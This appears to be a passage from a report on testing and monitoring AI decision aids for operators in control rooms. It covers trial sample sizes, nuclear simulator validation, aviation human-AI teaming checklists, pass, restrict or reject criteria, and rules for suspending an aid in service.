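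Running ten operators three times each gives weaker evidence than running 30 operators once, because someone who succeeds the first time will probably succeed again. If each person's results were moderately similar across runs, the 30 runs might be equivalent to only about 15 independent ones, and the upper limit would be about 18%.

A small trial is more likely to detect serious harm than a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 92%, testers would need roughly 120 runs in each group. About a dozen in each would be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 20%. If developers can run only a few sessions with professional operators, the aid should give wrong advice in a large share of them.

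#### Adding evidence in stages

Developers can learn more from a small trial by combining it with evidence that is easier to collect. They can first run the aid on recordings of past events, with hard cases added. Next, they can run it in a working control room with its output hidden from the operators and, as Wang and Baiocchi point out, record what it would have recommended. Thousands of such cases give a good estimate of how often the advice is wrong, but they don't show how people respond to it.

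If the aid gave wrong advice in at most 1% of urgent events during hidden running, wrong advice could cause failures in at most 1% of such events, even if every operator who received it failed. The simulator trial would then need only a rough measure of how operators respond to wrong advice. This holds only if the hidden running covered the relevant conditions. For example, running a grid aid through a mild winter would provide little evidence of how it performs in an ice storm.

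Reliability models can fill some of the other gaps. If a trial measures how long operators take to detect, diagnose and act, an analyst can use a model to estimate how many would miss an untested deadline. The models can't predict how often operators will follow the aid when it is wrong. Measuring that requires watching people use it, preferably the professionals who will use it at work.

### Nuclear validation and aviation checklists

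The NRC's NUREG-0711 guidance comes closest to a full test of this kind. It describes integrated system validation, in which licensed operators use the complete control room, including its software and procedures, in a realistic simulator. The validation team must be independent of the designers. Participants can't come from the design organisation or be chosen for their known skill, and the plant has to consider crews of the minimum permitted size.

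The guidance also makes it harder to choose flattering scenarios. Plants shouldn't favour events that are easy to simulate, familiar from textbooks or certain to end well. They have to include failures of sensors, automation and displays, as well as situations designed to cause human errors and show whether crews recover. The guidance doesn't specifically mention an aid that works normally but gives bad advice, though a plant could include one in these categories.

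Before the test, the plant has to state which measures it will use to pass or fail the design and which it will use only to help explain the results. The standard for passing can come from an engineering requirement, an existing system, a group of earlier systems or expert judgement. For a decision aid, the deadline is a natural requirement and crews working without the aid are a natural comparison, but the guidance doesn't require that comparison. It also doesn't set the number of crews to test. The plant has to document its statistical reasoning, allow a margin because performance may vary more in real use than in the test, and resolve any failure on a pass-or-fail measure before the design is accepted.

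Even a good validation leaves out some real pressures. The NRC gives the example of a simulator in which safety and production don't conflict. A real operator may hesitate to shut down a chemical reactor because it would cost money, but a participant in a simulation doesn't face that pressure.

The proposals for AI in aviation cover more topics but require less proof. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) gives designers 165 questions in eight areas, from how people make sense of the AI's output to staffing and legal liability. Of these, 51 overlap with EASA's guidance. Several would make good test scenarios, such as whether users have seen the AI give bad advice during training and whether they have enough independent displays to check it. Designers answer each question "yes", "no", "not applicable" or "to be decided", and justify their answer.

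Kirwan tried the questions on FOCUS, a cockpit aid for a lone pilot who has been startled, for instance by a lightning strike. It uses body sensors to detect the startle, compares where the pilot is looking with where they should look, and highlights the instrument that needs attention. After the first simulator trials, a one-day review with the design team raised 27 issues for further work. One result was a spoken cue to back up the visual one.

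Some of the "yes" answers show why a checklist can't replace a performance test. The team answered "yes" to whether the aid could explain itself, but noted that pilots had little time for explanations when they were about to lose control. It also answered "yes" to whether pilots trusted the aid without trusting it too much, because the pilots had noticed some anomalies, including times when the aid should have switched off and didn't. But it is much easier to notice that an aid has stayed on too long than that it has highlighted the wrong instrument. Kirwan says the questions are mainly meant to support designers, not to certify products, and they seem useful for that.

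SESAR, the research programme behind CODA, has a process for assessing human performance. According to Kirwan, it covers roles, the interface, teamwork and the move into operation, and produces an argument for where a design meets human-factors principles and where it doesn't. The strength of that argument depends on the tests behind it, which can be small. The Madrid trial of CODA, for example, had only four controllers.

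Developers in another SESAR project, JARVIS, still had more basic questions. Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming*, asked 20 people involved in developing its assistants for cockpits, control rooms and airports about their unresolved concerns. The developers wanted to know how to get users to trust an assistant, and whether it should be a teammate or just a tool. The workshop lasted 25 minutes and tested no assistant, so it shows what developers worry about but not what works. A trial also should not aim to increase trust, because operators should trust an aid less in the cases where it is often wrong.

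Aviation could combine the two approaches by using Kirwan's questions to find what might go wrong and NRC-style validation to measure whether it does.

### Pass, restrict or reject

The criteria below combine the nuclear guidance, the aviation proposals and the experiments on reliance. No regulator has adopted them as a set. "Harm" means the number of failures weighted by severity.

| Test | Pass | Restrict | Reject |
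|---|---|---|---|
| Harm under the tight deadline | Clearly lower with the aid, in hard cases as well as routine ones | Lower only in some conditions, which staff or software can recognise in time | Not lower overall, or lower only if hard cases stay rare and nobody can recognise them |
| Worst result of wrong advice | No worse than an unaided operator's failures | Worse, but another safeguard can stop it in time | Catastrophic, with nothing to stop it in time |
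| Aid silent or switched off | Operators do as well as those who never had it | They do so only with regular unaided practice | They no longer have a safe manual method |
| Help late or absent | The operator can reach a safe state alone | Safe only with a second person already present | Safe only if help arrives sooner than it realistically can |

The developer, the operator's employer and the regulator should agree on what "clearly lower" means before the trial. The aid's overall result should be its worst in any row, because a large average benefit doesn't make up for leaving operators with no safe way to work when the aid fails. Missing evidence shouldn't count as a pass. If nobody has tested how operators handle wrong advice under the tight deadline, the aid isn't ready for urgent decisions, though it might be acceptable where operators have ample time.

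Based on the first test, the hypothetical chemical-plant aid would qualify for restricted use if its hard cases were recognisable. It greatly reduces harm in routine cases, but it increases harm in hard ones if acting on wrong advice is twice as bad as other failures. If sensors disagree in most of the hard cases, the software could show only the readings whenever they disagree, without recommending a response. Testers would then have to check that operators cope when the recommendation disappears.

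If nobody can recognise the hard cases in time, the aid would fail the criteria. Its developer could reasonably object that if only a tenth of urgent events are hard, the aid still reduces total harm, and rejecting it would allow failures it could have prevented. On the invented figures, the aid would do more harm than good only if more than about two-fifths of urgent events were hard. A plant with years of records might know that its share is far lower and could defend using the aid, but a plant without such records would have to guess how common hard events are.

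### Monitoring in service

Even an aid that passes should start with limited use, because a trial lasting a few days can't show what operators will do after a year. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months, to see how people and AI adapt to each other, and close monitoring for the first six to twelve months of operation. The NRC expects plants to track human performance from the time they first load fuel, and to catch any decline before it compromises safety. Plants don't have to repeat the whole validation periodically, and can use simulator training sessions to look for problems.

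A useful record would include each recommendation, what the operator did, how much time was left and what the right answer turned out to be. Air traffic control systems already log every controller action and controllers' conversations with pilots and supervisors, according to Gaube and colleagues. The right answer is harder to establish, because when an operator rejects a recommendation and nothing goes wrong, the recommendation might have worked too. An expert therefore has to review a sample of both accepted and rejected recommendations.

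The plant also needs to decide in advance when to suspend the aid. It could review urgent recommendations in batches of 30 and stop using the aid if five or more in a batch were wrong. If the true error rate were still 5%, this rule would suspend the aid unnecessarily in fewer than 2% of batches. If the rate had risen to 20%, the rule would detect the increase in about 74% of batches. But a single plant might take years to have 30 urgent events, so plants that use the same aid should pool their records.

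Regular simulator sessions can test how well operators perform without the aid and how they respond to a rare failure that hasn't happened yet, neither of which monitoring can show. The aid should be switched off in some sessions and give wrong advice in others. The developer should also run every new version on the same recorded events as the old one. If the advice changes for any of those events, operators should face them in the simulator before the new version goes into the control room.
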